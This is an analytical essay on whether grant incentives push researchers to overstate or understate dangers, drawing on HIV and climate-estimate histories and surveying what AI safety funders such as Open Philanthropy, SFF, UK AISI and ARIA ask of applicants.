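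Abrupt changes in a funder's rules are useful because scientists' beliefs rarely change in the same week. If r and k stay the same, a sudden jump in s has to come from b or from a change in who applies. Following the same people before and after the new rules excludes a change in who applies.

It also helps to have a comparison group that the change didn't affect. In their study of economics papers, Rohner and colleagues also used papers from Britain as a comparison. The decline in flagged words disappeared when they counted the words in any context, so the choice of measure matters too.

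A newer change at NIH could help separate applicants' tailoring from the funder's own choices. According to Xie and colleagues, the agency introduced software in December 2025 to screen the text of applications, and a report that it checked for at least 235 terms came out in June 2026. Before that report, applicants hadn't seen the list and couldn't tailor their wording to it. If the terms became rarer in new grants during those months but not in applications, NIH's selection would be the likely cause. If they became rarer in applications after June, that would suggest tailoring.

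The results would probably be messier than this. Plaintiffs in a September 2026 lawsuit claim that NIH built the tool from words common in the grants it terminated in 2025. Many applicants could have guessed those words long before they saw a list.

Comparing what the same person writes to two funders cancels out the applicant's beliefs. If someone writes 20% to one funder and 12% to another in the same month, the eight-point difference equals the difference between the funders' rewards, divided by k. We still can't tell which figure is honest, because the first funder may reward alarm or the second may punish it.

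Qian and colleagues may already have the data to compare the promotional language that the same scientist uses with different funders. Some of the scientists whose proposals they obtained probably applied to both NIH and NSF, though their published analysis treats the agencies separately. But NIH and NSF fund different kinds of research, so a scientist may have good reason to describe two projects differently.

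Applicants' private estimates would be the most direct evidence, because subtracting them from the stated estimates would show how much each applicant exaggerated. They could also show which of the model's two incentives applicants face. If the funder rewards alarm, all applicants should state higher figures than they privately believe. If it rewards moderation, the least worried should overstate and the most worried should understate.

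Random error can look like moderation. People who are unsure may say 50% one day and 30% the next, even with no incentive to change their answer. Applicants who gave unusually high or low private estimates would then tend to write figures closer to the average in their applications. To correct for this, a researcher could ask for the private estimate twice and see how much it changes.

The applicant's belief is also fixed in the model, although people can come to believe what they repeatedly write. An applicant who started at 10% and has argued for 15% in several applications may eventually give 15% in private too. The comparison would then show no exaggeration, even if the funder's reward had changed the applicant's mind.

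## Whether researchers funded to study a danger overstate it

Only ten of the 139 words in the hype lexicon describe a grave problem, so the grant studies are weak evidence of how people describe a threat when money depends on it. HIV and climate change provide better evidence, because researchers could later compare the estimates with measurements. The HIV estimates were too high, but several climate projections were too low.

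Neither case involves grant applications. The HIV figures came from UN agencies, and most of the climate projections came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a UN body that assesses research for governments.

### How UNAIDS overestimated HIV

UNAIDS, the UN's joint programme on HIV and AIDS, publishes global estimates with the World Health Organization. It also urges governments to do more about the disease, so it could gain from high figures. In 2006 it estimated that 39.5 million people were living with HIV. Its *AIDS epidemic update* (2007) put the number at 33.2 million, 16% lower.

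The epidemic hadn't shrunk. When the agencies applied their new methods to 2006, they got 32.7 million, according to WHO's *Global HIV prevalence has levelled off*. So the number of people with the virus had risen by about half a million, while the published estimate fell by more than six million. The 2006 estimate had also been too confident. Its range ran from 34.7 to 47.1 million in UNAIDS's report, which excludes the revised figure. (WHO's press release gives the lower end as 24.5 million, probably a typing error.)

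A UNAIDS official said India accounted for about half of the reduction, according to a United Nations (2007) summary of a press conference. Angola, Kenya, Mozambique, Nigeria and Zimbabwe accounted for roughly another fifth. UNAIDS had reported that 0.9% of Indian adults had HIV, but a household survey in 2005–2006 found 0.28%. India had also increased its monitoring sites from 155 in 1998 to more than 1,100 in 2006. Household surveys can miss people at high risk, such as sex workers, so the agencies combined the survey data with data from the monitoring sites.

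In much of Africa, UNAIDS had extrapolated HIV prevalence from blood tests at antenatal clinics. According to KFF Health News' *UNAIDS/WHO Lower Global HIV/AIDS Estimates*, women at these clinics were more likely than other women to live in cities and be sexually active. Household surveys found prevalence only about 80% as high as the clinics did. UNAIDS therefore began multiplying clinic figures by about 0.8 for countries with widespread epidemics and no survey. Previously it had adjusted only rural clinics' figures.

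UNAIDS also began assuming that people typically survive eleven years without treatment, rather than nine. This lowered its estimates of deaths and new infections but not of people living with HIV. If the number of infected people stays at one million, about 111,000 die each year when average survival is nine years, and about 91,000 when it is eleven.

Most of the errors were overestimates. UNAIDS lists survey results for 30 countries, 28 of which also have an earlier estimate for 2001. The estimate was higher than the survey result in 25 countries, the same in Mali and lower in Senegal and Uganda. Some surveys took place years later, so part of the gap could be a real decline. But a decline can't explain the gap in Kenya, where the 2001 estimate was 15.0% and a 2003 survey found 6.7%. People with HIV survive for about a decade, so prevalence can't halve in two years.

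A single flawed method can produce this one-sided record without deliberate exaggeration. Countries that relied on antenatal clinics shared the same upward error, so the 25 overestimates aren't 25 independent pieces of evidence.

### James Chin's charge and the agency's reply

James Chin, an epidemiologist who used to run the WHO unit that tracked and forecast AIDS, wrote in the New Zealand Herald that UNAIDS had "systematically exaggerated" the pandemic and that this had been "useful for raising money". In an earlier interview, quoted in The American Spectator's *An Epidemic of Falsehoods*, he said that the UN didn't "falsify per se", but that every step of the calculation had a range and "almost consistently the high end was chosen".

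The original 2006 estimate exceeded the revised one by 21%, and small choices of this kind would be enough to produce that gap. If an estimate is the product of three numbers and someone sets each of them 6.5% too high, the result is 21% too high. Each choice could still be defensible on its own.

Months before the revision, UNAIDS's *Response to the book The AIDS Pandemic* (2007) had rejected Chin's argument. The agency wrote that its data were "not influenced by political or fundraising agendas" and that outside experts, led by an academic at Imperial College, recommended its methods. After the revision, Paul De Lay of UNAIDS called the charge "absurd" and said rigging the numbers would be technically impossible. Kevin De Cock of WHO said that rigging them would require too many people at too many levels, and that the money went to the Global Fund and other bodies, not to WHO.

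These arguments are good against a conspiracy to invent numbers, but weaker against Chin's claim about choosing high-end values. Experts who all think that underestimating AIDS is the worse mistake could each choose high values without coordinating. Officials can also want more money for a cause even if the money doesn't pass through their own agency.

UNAIDS's response to new surveys is better evidence in its favour. Twelve of the listed countries had their latest survey in 2004 or earlier. For all twelve, the 2005 estimates that UNAIDS published in 2006 were within 1.5 percentage points of the survey result, with six below it, five above it and one equal to it. UNAIDS had also cut its figure for Kenya to 6.7% by 2004, which an agency determined to keep the total high would be unlikely to do.

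UNAIDS was slower to apply the lesson to countries without surveys, such as Nigeria. *How AIDS in Africa Was Overstated* (Timberg, 2006), published in the Washington Post in April, reported that urban clinics had skewed the early projections. UNAIDS's expert group recommended the wider correction that year, and the agency included it in its global estimates in 2007. The delay could reflect ordinary caution or a reluctance to publish lower numbers, and we can't tell which from the published figures.

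Chin's complaint about forecasts is harder to dismiss. He wrote that Peter Piot, the head of UNAIDS, had predicted in 1997 that AIDS would cut through Asian populations "like a hot knife through cold butter". In 2007 UNAIDS acknowledged that infection had remained contained in Asia's general populations, though it stressed that epidemics among sex workers, drug users and men who have sex with men still affected very large numbers of people. Surveys in 1997 could not have disproved Piot's prediction. But one vivid remark isn't an official estimate, and it doesn't establish that money motivated him.

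Chin also thought the revised total was too high and put the true number at 25 million. But he conceded in VAX Report's *HIV prevalence estimates* that even half the reported infections in sub-Saharan Africa would be "a huge problem". UNAIDS may therefore have had little need to exaggerate. It also used the improving trend to ask for support. In UN News' *Revised UN estimates show over 33 million people worldwide living with HIV*, Piot described falling infections and deaths as "a return on investment" and called for expanded efforts.

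### Climate projections compared with outcomes

Sceptics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to attract attention and research money. In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) argue that scientists more often err by understating, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They drew on several earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened.

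| Projection | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 2001 report: rise of under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Too low |
| Temperature, 2001 report | 0.33°C of warming in 16 years, in the upper part of the range | None clear |
| Summer Arctic sea ice, models in the 2007 report | Less ice in 2007 than any model had simulated | Too low |
| Sea level, first report (1990) | Less rise than the median projection | Too high |
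| Temperature, first report (1990) | Less warming than projected | Too high |

Brysse and colleagues also considered hurricanes and thawing permafrost. The IPCC's claims about hurricanes were close to those of a separate group of experts. The projections left out permafrost entirely, though its thawing could release large amounts of greenhouse gases.

In 2008 the climatologist James Risbey checked words such as "catastrophic", "urgent" and "irreversible" in writing about climate change against the findings they described. He judged the language reasonable.

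The table supports the modest claim that IPCC reports after the first one didn't systematically exaggerate these quantities and underestimated some important ones. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they cover a small share of all climate projections and that some of the comparisons use overlapping data. They also note that projections might lag behind a climate that doesn't respond linearly, in which case scientists could underestimate change without holding anything back.

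### Why scientists might hold back

Brysse and colleagues think scientific norms are part of the cause. Scientists value restraint and detachment, so they are suspicious of claims that provoke strong emotion and demand more evidence for them. They may also distrust colleagues who sound dramatic.

Outside critics can also push researchers to understate a danger. In January 1992, NASA scientists measured high levels of a chlorine compound over the Arctic, and in February they warned that a major ozone hole could form that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole appeared. A Washington Times editorial accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Brysse and colleagues know of no comparable case in which environmentalists attacked scientists for not being dramatic enough. In 2011,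 a hole did form over the Arctic, comparable to those seen in some years over Antarctica.

Some scientists described this caution in interviews. Neil Harris, who contributed to two IPCC reports, said that each had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. Jonathan Shanklin, who co-discovered the Antarctic ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses were often worse than the published ones, though this was his impression and nobody measured the gap.

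Scientists can also understate a danger by leaving out a number. Before the IPCC's 2007 report, observers had found parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than models predicted. The IPCC considered rough estimates of how much this might add to sea level, but the methods were new and had not passed peer review. It projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100 and stated that the figure excluded rapid changes in ice flow. Individual scientists soon published estimates as high as two metres.

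Several of the IPCC authors told interviewers that this was the best judgement possible at the time. Brysse and colleagues think it equally plausible that the IPCC authors were too cautious, though they admit it is too early to know. Michael Oppenheimer, one of the four Brysse authors, had already criticised the decision in print, so he wasn't a neutral judge. In any case, readers who overlooked the caveat would have found the number reassuring.

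In *The best case for worst case scenarios*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2019) calls the evidence for the "least drama" thesis "weak tea". He thinks the ice-sheet case reflects a preference for results that scientists can calculate. He takes the failed ozone warning as a lesson that scientists should state more clearly what a prediction depends on. That warning is also an odd example of least drama, since the scientists did warn of a danger. It is better evidence of how critics punish scientists for false alarms.

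Schmidt also points to scientists who made dramatic claims anyway. Some predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending a curve, and others predicted in 2008 that global cooling was imminent. He and other critics objected because the physical basis was poor, not because the claims were dramatic. A later claim that collapsing ice shelves would cause rapid ice loss became more moderate after better statistical analysis. Schmidt adds that the thesis that scientists are reticent is hard to refute, because reticent scientists won't admit to it.

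His counterexamples show that the norm doesn't silence everyone, but Brysse and colleagues never claimed that it did. In a comment under the article, a fellow scientist signing as Stefan argued that dramatic predictions are exceptions and that scientists who make them risk ridicule and public attacks. He also thought that writing by consensus favours what most participants can accept. If so, a committee's report could be more muted than its members' views.

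### What decides the direction

Two cases are enough to show that people who study a threat can overestimate or underestimate it, but not how often they do either, especially since both cases drew attention because someone alleged bias. The conditions below are therefore hypotheses.

In both cases, much of the error came from the method. Data from antenatal clinics made HIV look more common than it was, and climate models handled fast-moving ice badly. Incentives could still have affected how long people kept using a flawed method and how hard they looked for a better one. We can't separate these causes just by knowing that an estimate was wrong.

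Errors in an estimate don't last as long when people can check it, but they can still be too high or too low. Household surveys corrected the HIV figures country by country, while the future of the West Antarctic ice sheet was uncertain enough that scientists could give a low number or none. An estimated probability of an AI catastrophe would be harder to correct than either, because no survey can measure it and a year could pass without a catastrophe whether the risk is low or high.

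Whether researchers overstate or understate a danger may depend more on which mistake is punished, and how soon. NASA's critics could see within three months that the ozone hole it had warned about hadn't appeared. Most scientists who underestimate the sea level of 2100 will be retired or dead before anyone can prove them wrong. Scientists therefore risk more by warning of a near danger than by understating a distant one. With HIV, there was also pressure against low estimates, because some campaigners feared that the 2007 revision would reduce funding.

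Whether the audience already accepts the threat probably matters too. Politicians and journalists were ready to call climate scientists alarmists, so a high estimate could damage the scientists' credibility. This resembles the reward for moderation in the earlier model. Donors who already regarded AIDS as an emergency had less reason to object to a high figure, which made exaggeration safer, but they also needed less persuading.

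The same researcher may face both kinds of audience. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind" between including every doubt, as science requires, and offering the "scary scenarios" that win media coverage. Sceptics often quote the part about scary scenarios as a confession, but Schneider added that each scientist has to balance being effective with being honest, and that he hoped this meant being both.

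## What AI safety funders ask applicants to show

Climate scientists had to consider readers who doubted the threat, but applicants for AI safety grants mostly write to funders who have already published their own reasons for worrying about AI. These applicants may therefore gain little by describing the danger as greater. If so, they would have to compete on their track record, their fit with the funder and their theory of impact, meaning their account of how the work would reduce the risk. The published calls and criteria mostly support this, but government funders often state the danger themselves too, and an applicant's view of the risk can still matter.

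### Who makes the case that AI is dangerous

In its 2025 technical call, Open Philanthropy worried that AI systems about as capable as people might accidentally develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and that the methods that keep such systems in check might fail once AI becomes far more capable. It listed 21 research areas, such as testing whether a model can hide dangerous abilities from its evaluators. Staff might ask applicants to connect their proposals to these worries, but an applicant could do that without stating how likely either problem was.

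Open Philanthropy starred eight of the areas as favourites and warned that it would set a high bar for three others, including conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and how to reduce them. An applicant who proposed mainly to argue about the danger would therefore have found it harder to get funding than one who proposed an experiment.

Open Philanthropy also ran a call for AI governance, which closed in January 2026, after the funder had become Coefficient Giving. The call was based on the view that AI could cause catastrophic harm soon, for example within 15 years. The 2026 calls follow the same pattern. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) told the university's scientists about one that funds efforts to bring new people into the field. In that call, Coefficient Giving raises the possibility that AI will change civilisation at least as much as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions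 did. In a biosecurity call with a 500-word first submission, Coefficient Giving warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to develop.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund doesn't need persuading that AI is dangerous either. When it announced a 2026 round for research on enhancing human abilities, it warned that AI could replace the human species if humanity isn't careful. It also quoted a statement, signed by heads of AI companies and prominent researchers, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

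Government funders can be just as explicit. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British government body that funds ambitious research. Its call for cybersecurity projects, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), describes security flaws that AI models had recently found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. ARIA also estimated that a robust solution to the kind of attack it has in mind would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year, so applicants don't have to put a figure on the problem themselves.

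Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) leaves more of this to the applicant. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, funds research on keeping AI systems from acting against their developers' intentions. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gives applicants 500 words to describe their project and suggests that they explain why the problem is important and relevant to UK AISI's research priorities. An applicant could easily use problem language here. But UK AISI assesses whether the problem is well defined and whether the applicant understands it, so a grimmer description wouldn't obviously score higher.

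### What applicants have to show instead

In the first stage of its governance call, Open Philanthropy looked mainly at applicants' track record, strategic judgement and theory of impact, which it calls a "theory of change". Good strategic judgement included being open about one's reasoning and paying attention to the scale of the stakes. An applicant who put the chance of human extinction at 60% without explaining why would presumably do badly on openness, even if the reader was very worried about that risk.

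Open Philanthropy did ask applicants to assess the risk that their own project might fail or do harm. It told them to focus on the most likely and most serious problems instead of listing every one. The ARM Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks from AI, gives examples of such harm in *Our grantmaking process*. It tries to screen out work that could substantially speed up AI progress or make dangerous AI look safe. Applicants have a reason to play down these risks, so the same application could overstate the danger of AI and understate the danger of the project.

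The Long-Term Future Fund looks closely at who is applying. In 2023 its staff members Linch Zhang and Caleb Parikh published a list of fictional grants, based on real applications, to show donors what their money would buy. One was a $55,000 stipend for a "highly-recommended" computer science graduate to investigate new ways AI models fail. The descriptions cover the person, the work and the cost, and none mentions how likely a catastrophe is.

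Zhang also described a typical borderline applicant: a recent graduate of a top university who wants to do independent research but whose proposal isn't especially compelling. More dedication, a stronger track record or signs of exceptional talent would help the application, and evidence of deceitfulness would hurt it. From March 2022 to March 2023, the fund approved 263 of 878 applications (30%), with an average grant of about $35,000.

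Zhang and Parikh advised applicants not to model their proposals on the highest-ranked examples, and didn't expect doing so to improve anyone's chances. Applicants may not believe them. Some British academics embellished their impact statements despite similar assurances.

UK AISI judges first-stage applications to the Alignment Project on whether they are relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and on whether the team can deliver. To count as innovative, a proposal should show originality and "go beyond incremental improvements". This criterion encourages applicants to use promise language more than problem language, much as the ERC's demand for ground-breaking research does.

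AISI also assigns shortlisted applicants a research sponsor, who helps them refine their applications over about four weeks. So if the final version of an application uses stronger or milder language than the first, the sponsor may have suggested the change. A panel that doesn't include the sponsors then assesses the applications. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, the project's other backers may also score them by their own criteria.

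ARIA has asked applicants to show that their work matters to its programme, a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build "gatekeeper" systems that use mathematical proofs to check whether other AI systems are safe. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Proposal Guidelines* (2024), for work on the underlying mathematics, asked for a four-page proposal explaining why the approach was "plausibly critical". Applicants also had to list the technical obstacles and explain how the project differed from what they would do without ARIA's money. *Safeguarded AI TA1.4 Proposal Guidelines* (2024) set a similar test for work on the programme's social side.

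When funders ask what would happen without the grant, a researcher who would do the work anyway has a reason not to say so, and reviewers would find this hard to check. The Challenge Fund, another AISI scheme, is meant for research that would not otherwise happen, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

Some applicants have to make numerical forecasts. In *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for an organisation to develop the programme's machine learning, ARIA asked teams to propose measures of progress and test existing tools against them. Teams then had to predict how the results would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. Unlike a risk estimate, such a forecast could soon have been checked, which would have exposed any team that promised too much.

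| Programme | What applicants must argue | What the funder judges |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical research (2025) | How the project fits a research area and, if asked, the funder's two worries | Fit with the research areas, then the research plan, timeline and budget |
| Open Philanthropy, governance (to January 2026) | How the work would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe | Theory of impact, track record and strategic judgement, then project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale |
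| Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) | A plan for impact | Fit with the fund's mission and Jaan Tallinn's priorities, and the evaluators' own views |
| Long-Term Future Fund (2023) | Why the project is worth its cost | Benefits, drawbacks, cost, the applicant's quality and their fit with the project |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project (2025) | What the problem is, why it matters, and how a new approach would solve it | Relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness in practice, and team |
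| ARIA, machine learning (2025) | Why each research direction is promising and why it is difficult | Technical ability, and plans for governance and security |

The criteria in the table don't include the applicant's estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Staff can still ask about it in conversation, particularly for larger grants, where Open Philanthropy discusses its biggest concerns and uncertainties with the applicant.

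### One enthusiast or an average score

Funders also differ in how they combine several readers' opinions. At the Long-Term Future Fund, one person assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is above a threshold. The threshold rose from between 2.0 and 2.5 to 2.9 in mid-2023, as the fund received more and better applications and fewer donations. The ARM Fund uses the same scale, probably with a threshold between 2.5 and 3.

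The Long-Term Future Fund's managers mainly try to judge whether a grant belongs above or below the threshold, so the difference between scores of 4 and 5 may not mean much. They generally don't use the scores to track explicit cost-effectiveness estimates. If they did, they would need a risk estimate for the calculation, and the applicant's own estimate might matter more.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has each of its recommenders estimate how valuable additional money would be to each applicant. According to the fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement*, the process favours projects that at least one recommender is excited to fund over projects that every recommender likes.

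Suppose three readers score a proposal 5, 1 and 1. The average is 2.3, so the Long-Term Future Fund would have rejected it in 2023, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund might have funded it because of the first reader's high score. A proposal that all three scored at 3 would have passed at the Long-Term Future Fund but might have excited nobody at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An unusual argument about AI risk that convinces one reader in three therefore has a better chance there.

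Applicants now face a more complicated process than that 2022 description suggests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expects to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. Its main round has six general recommenders and two newer tracks with three recommenders each. The Freedom Track covers work to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and the Fairness Track covers work that uses AI to help people who lack power. There are also separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Recommenders change from round to round, so an applicant rejected in one round may find a more sympathetic recommender in a later one.

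Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund first need a speculation grant to be sure of consideration. Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers chooses the individuals who make these quick grants. When the fund introduced the scheme on the Effective Altruism Forum, it said these individuals are volunteers whose budgets can grow through adjustments it calls "impact futures".

The fund reports that over 95% of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant. Applications without one seldom reach evaluation, so this figure would be high even if most applicants didn't receive a speculation grant.

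Recommenders only have to skim each eligible application, so the opening lines probably matter a lot. Relabelling a project to suit a particular track should matter less, because the fund considers every eligible application in the main round for all three tracks, even though applicants can flag theirs for the Freedom or Fairness Track.

### Where the applicant's view of the risk still matters

Some applicants ask for money to study how large the risk from AI is. Open Philanthropy's governance call covered research on how AI might cause a catastrophe and how soon powerful AI might arrive. An applicant could propose to examine the evidence for a claim about the risk or to collect expert forecasts. Such applicants have to discuss how large the risk might be, but they could win funding by promising a careful estimate rather than a high one.

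The same call didn't require applicants to agree with the funder. Open Philanthropy expected many strong applicants to hold views significantly different from those of its staff, who disagree with one another on many points. But it thought that familiarity with the perspective behind its grants would improve an applicant's odds. An applicant could read this as advice to sound like the funder, even if the funder only meant that people should understand its goals.

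A funder's limits on what it will pay for can put more direct pressure on applicants. The governance call excluded work that wasn't likely to be of major relevance to global catastrophic risks. A lawyer studying who is liable when a hospital's AI makes a mistake, for example, would have had to connect that work to a global catastrophe or apply elsewhere. The connection might be real, since liability rules could also make AI companies more careful with dangerous systems, but the lawyer would have a reason to overstate it.

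Reviewers' beliefs about risk also affect how they judge a project's theory of impact. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% and attributes a fifth of that risk to AI systems that only pretend to be safe during training. A project that would prevent 1% of those catastrophes would lower the total risk by 0.01 percentage points (5% × 20% × 1%).

When everyone in the competition works on AI safety, talking up a particular failure helps an applicant more than talking up the danger of AI in general. If the applicant persuades the reviewer that the total risk is 10%, the project looks twice as valuable, but so does every other AI safety project under review. Persuading the reviewer that AI systems pretending to be safe account for two fifths of the risk makes only this project and similar ones look more valuable.

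AI safety projects sometimes compete with projects in other fields. The Long-Term Future Fund also pays for work on pandemics, and some of its managers and advisers thought that it shouldn't fund any biosecurity if it had only $100,000 to spend in six months. In that kind of competition, a higher estimate of the total risk from AI would favour AI projects. The managers would presumably rely on their own estimates, since they judge grants by their "subjective worldviews".

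The claim that applicants don't compete by giving higher estimates of the risk holds best for technical researchers applying to a programme devoted to AI safety. It holds less well for people who study the risk itself and for those whose subject is only loosely connected to catastrophe.

### Catastrophe, security and assurance

Private funders tend to write about catastrophe and misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing goals nobody gave them. Open Philanthropy's two calls refer to global catastrophic risks, a disaster, and AI that schemes against its developers. Government funders more often write about reliability, security and disruption. ARIA opened the main part of its 2025 call by saying that AI is "brilliant in many ways" but that its unreliability limits its usefulness. It then promised quantitative safety guarantees in fields such as energy and transport, where it put the potential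 value at billions of pounds.

UK AISI justifies its Challenge Fund by warning that AI failures or misuse could disrupt financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, and that "bad actors" try to get around safeguards. It writes about resilience when describing a separate grant programme on risks to society. Both describe serious but familiar harms, which a reader can find plausible without believing that AI might escape human control.

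The Alignment Project doesn't fit this division. UK AISI's guidance for applicants refers openly to misaligned systems and the need to keep AI under human control. One reason could be that some of the money comes from outside government. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders among the backers. AISI also wanted applications from people who already worked on alignment. On LessWrong, a web forum where many of them discuss their research, The Alignment Project invited ideas from outside its own agenda and pointed readers to lists of problems by AI companies and the non-profit laboratory Redwood Research.

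Some researchers who study alignment also receive money from ARIA. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 small projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Five of the titles contain "safe", "safer" or "safety", one contains "alignment", and none mentions catastrophe. The "alignment" project is Vanessa Kosoy's research agenda, so ARIA evidently doesn't reject people for using the word. Applicants may have tailored the other titles to ARIA, or ARIA may attract people who work on proofs and verification.

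Private funders' vocabulary varies too. Open Philanthropy's technical call includes a group of research areas on predicting AI behaviour from first principles, which it compares to the way engineers come to trust nuclear power plants and rockets, a comparison ARIA could also have used. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a call about health and wellbeing as AI advances, with special attention to people in low- and middle-income countries. An economist could apply without mentioning misalignment. Coefficient Giving expects to spend $10–30 million on the call, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

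Many differences in vocabulary also come from differences in the research. "Assurance" is an ordinary technical term for evidence that a system meets its requirements, and a team that proves software correct would use it with any funder. The team would be tailoring its language if it described the same work as a defence against misaligned AI in one application and a way to secure power stations in another, though both descriptions could be accurate.

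### Criteria that change within a year

The words that suit a funder can also go out of date quickly. In April 2025, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation to develop the machine learning for its gatekeeper systems. By November, it had stopped selecting an organisation because it expected many of the capabilities it wanted to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). In May 2026, it rewrote the programme's rationale to focus on mathematical assurance and cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

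The ARIA cybersecurity call that followed offers £20 million, mostly for teams that build software and prove that it has certain security properties. ARIA looks for teams that can credibly get their results into widespread use. Every eight weeks, a separate team will try to break what the others have built, so exaggerated security claims might soon be disproved. The next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

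A researcher who applied to ARIA twice would probably have written about controlling advanced AI in 2025 and about hackers in 2026. Only ARIA's call for proposals would have changed, but someone comparing the applications might conclude that the researcher had become less worried about AI escaping control.

Several open calls have also ended. UK AISI awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in the Alignment Project's first round, but thinks it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026. Coefficient Giving has moved staff from its governance call to looking for important gaps, and hasn't decided when to invite applications again. In February 2026, it also stopped accepting proposals on using AI for forecasting. Open Philanthropy had planned to fund that call more generously before it decided to wind down its Forecasting Fund. When a funder looks for projects itself, researchers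 may have to make their case in conversations and private emails, with no public call to compare with what they wrote.

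## What the evidence predicts about how AI safety grantees present risk

Nobody seems to have studied the wording of AI safety applications, but evidence from other fields, combined with what AI safety funders ask for, supports five predictions. The table gives a rough probability for each, based on judgement rather than calculation. "Many" means at least half, and "mainly" means that selection explains more than half of the gap.

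| Prediction | Closest evidence | Where that evidence comes from | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants repeat the vocabulary of the call | Scientists changed their wording to suit NIH | Medicine, and mostly words to avoid | 90% |
| They exaggerate urgency, neglect and their own effect more than the probability of catastrophe | Academics admitted inflating the benefits of their work | Analogy, plus the questions AI safety funders ask | 65% |
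| They call the same work catastrophe prevention for one funder and reliability or security for another | AI funders use different vocabularies | AI safety, but only the funders' side | 80% |
| Grantees hold higher risk estimates mainly through selection | Worried people are more common in some groups of AI experts | AI experts, though not grantees | 70% |
| Many applications give no probability of catastrophe | Funders' calls don't ask for one | AI safety | 85% |

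### Repeating the words of the call

Scientists readily change their vocabulary when funding depends on it. Many of the sex researchers in Kempner's survey dropped sensitive words from their applications, and diversity language disappeared from many NIH grant summaries in 2025. These are both examples of avoiding words, and the evidence that applicants adopt the words a funder favours is weaker. It rests mostly on parallel trends in the wording of NIH's funding calls and of applications.

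In AI safety, some overlap with a funder's wording is almost unavoidable. An applicant who wanted to show that a project fitted one of the research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call would naturally use that area's name.

Whether calls change applicants' wording is less clear, because funders and applicants already use the same terms. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field in which funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities. Coefficient Giving is the magazine's main funder, so this criticism comes from within the field. An applicant who writes "scheming" may have picked up the word from a friend years before any call used it.

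Suppose a researcher's papers describe models that "deliberately underperform" on tests, while a funder's call for proposals uses the field's slang for this, "sandbagging". If the researcher's application uses "sandbagging" and their next paper goes back to "deliberately underperform", the call probably caused the change. If the wording of applications were no closer to the call they answered than to another funder's call on the same subject, that would count against the prediction.

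Applicants will probably copy less of a funder's language when the funder publishes less. The head of one AI policy group complained of never learning what results its donors expected, such as how many meetings it should hold with congressional officials. An applicant in that position has little funder language to copy and might imitate earlier grantees instead.

### What applicants have most reason to exaggerate

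In the earlier example, a reviewer valued a project by how much it would lower the total risk of an AI catastrophe. The reviewer could also multiply that reduction by the chance that nobody else would do the work, which is a measure of how neglected it is.

An applicant can increase a project's estimated value by 80% by raising the neglect figure from 50% to 90%, or double it by persuading the reviewer that the project would prevent 2% of the relevant catastrophes instead of 1%. A higher probability of catastrophe would still not change how AI safety projects rank against each other.

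Reviewers also know the overall debate on AI risk much better than they know what the applicant can achieve or what other researchers are planning, so exaggeration about those last two things is more useful to the applicant and harder to spot.

The British and Australian academics who admitted to embellishing had done so when answering questions about the benefits of their research. AI safety funders also ask for a theory of impact, and some ask what would happen without the grant. The prediction assumes that AI safety researchers embellish their answers too, but they might be more scrupulous, particularly if they think a badly spent grant makes a catastrophe more likely.

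Some critics already accuse the field of overstating how neglected its work is. One argues that testing and monitoring current models has commercial backing, because AI companies need to do it anyway to sell them, yet researchers present this work to philanthropists as a way to prevent extinction. The critic adds that Apollo Research, a non-profit at the time, had found ways to make AI companies pay for such work. If the critic is right, an applicant who calls such testing neglected is probably exaggerating, although companies may still avoid paying for tests that could embarrass them.

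Whether urgency helps an application depends on how long the project takes. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing papers. A reviewer who feels this way should prefer a six-month project to a four-year doctorate. Applicants therefore have reason to say that dangerous AI is close if their project is short, and that there is still time if they are doctoral students.

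If applicants overstate the probability of catastrophe, relative to their private estimates, by a larger factor than they overstate what their project would achieve, that would count against this prediction. One reason to give the prediction only a 65% chance is that applicants may have no private estimate of what their project would achieve.

### One project under two names

Applicants can honestly use different names for the same project with private and government funders, partly because AI safety and AI security overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes AI security as a related field that adapts AI safety's concerns to present-day systems.

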